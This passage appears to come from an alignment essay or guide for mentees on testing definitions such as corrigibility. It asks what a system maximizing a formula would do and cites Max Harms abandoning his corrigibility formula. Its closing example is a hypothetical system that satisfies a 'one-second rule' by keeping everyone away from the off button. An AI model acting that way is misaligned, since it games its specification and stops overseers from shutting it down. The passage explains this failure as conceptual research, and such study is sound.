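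The remaining step is to ask what a system would do if it maximized the quantity in the formula. Max Harms gave up his formula for corrigibility after asking this. Neth's result suggests starting with a list of whatever matters to the concept but is missing from the formula, then imagining each item at its lowest value. Even if this reveals no problem, the list may have left something out.

A terrible outcome doesn't always mean the definition is wrong, though. A factory that maximizes the weight of its nails makes useless nails, but the formula still measures weight correctly and is only a proxy for the nails' value. Similarly, a system that maximized the amount of optimization in the world could be a catastrophe even if its definition of optimization were right. The mentee should ask whether the word still fits what the system ends up doing. For example, "corrigible" doesn't fit a system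 that meets the one-second rule by keeping everyone away from the button.
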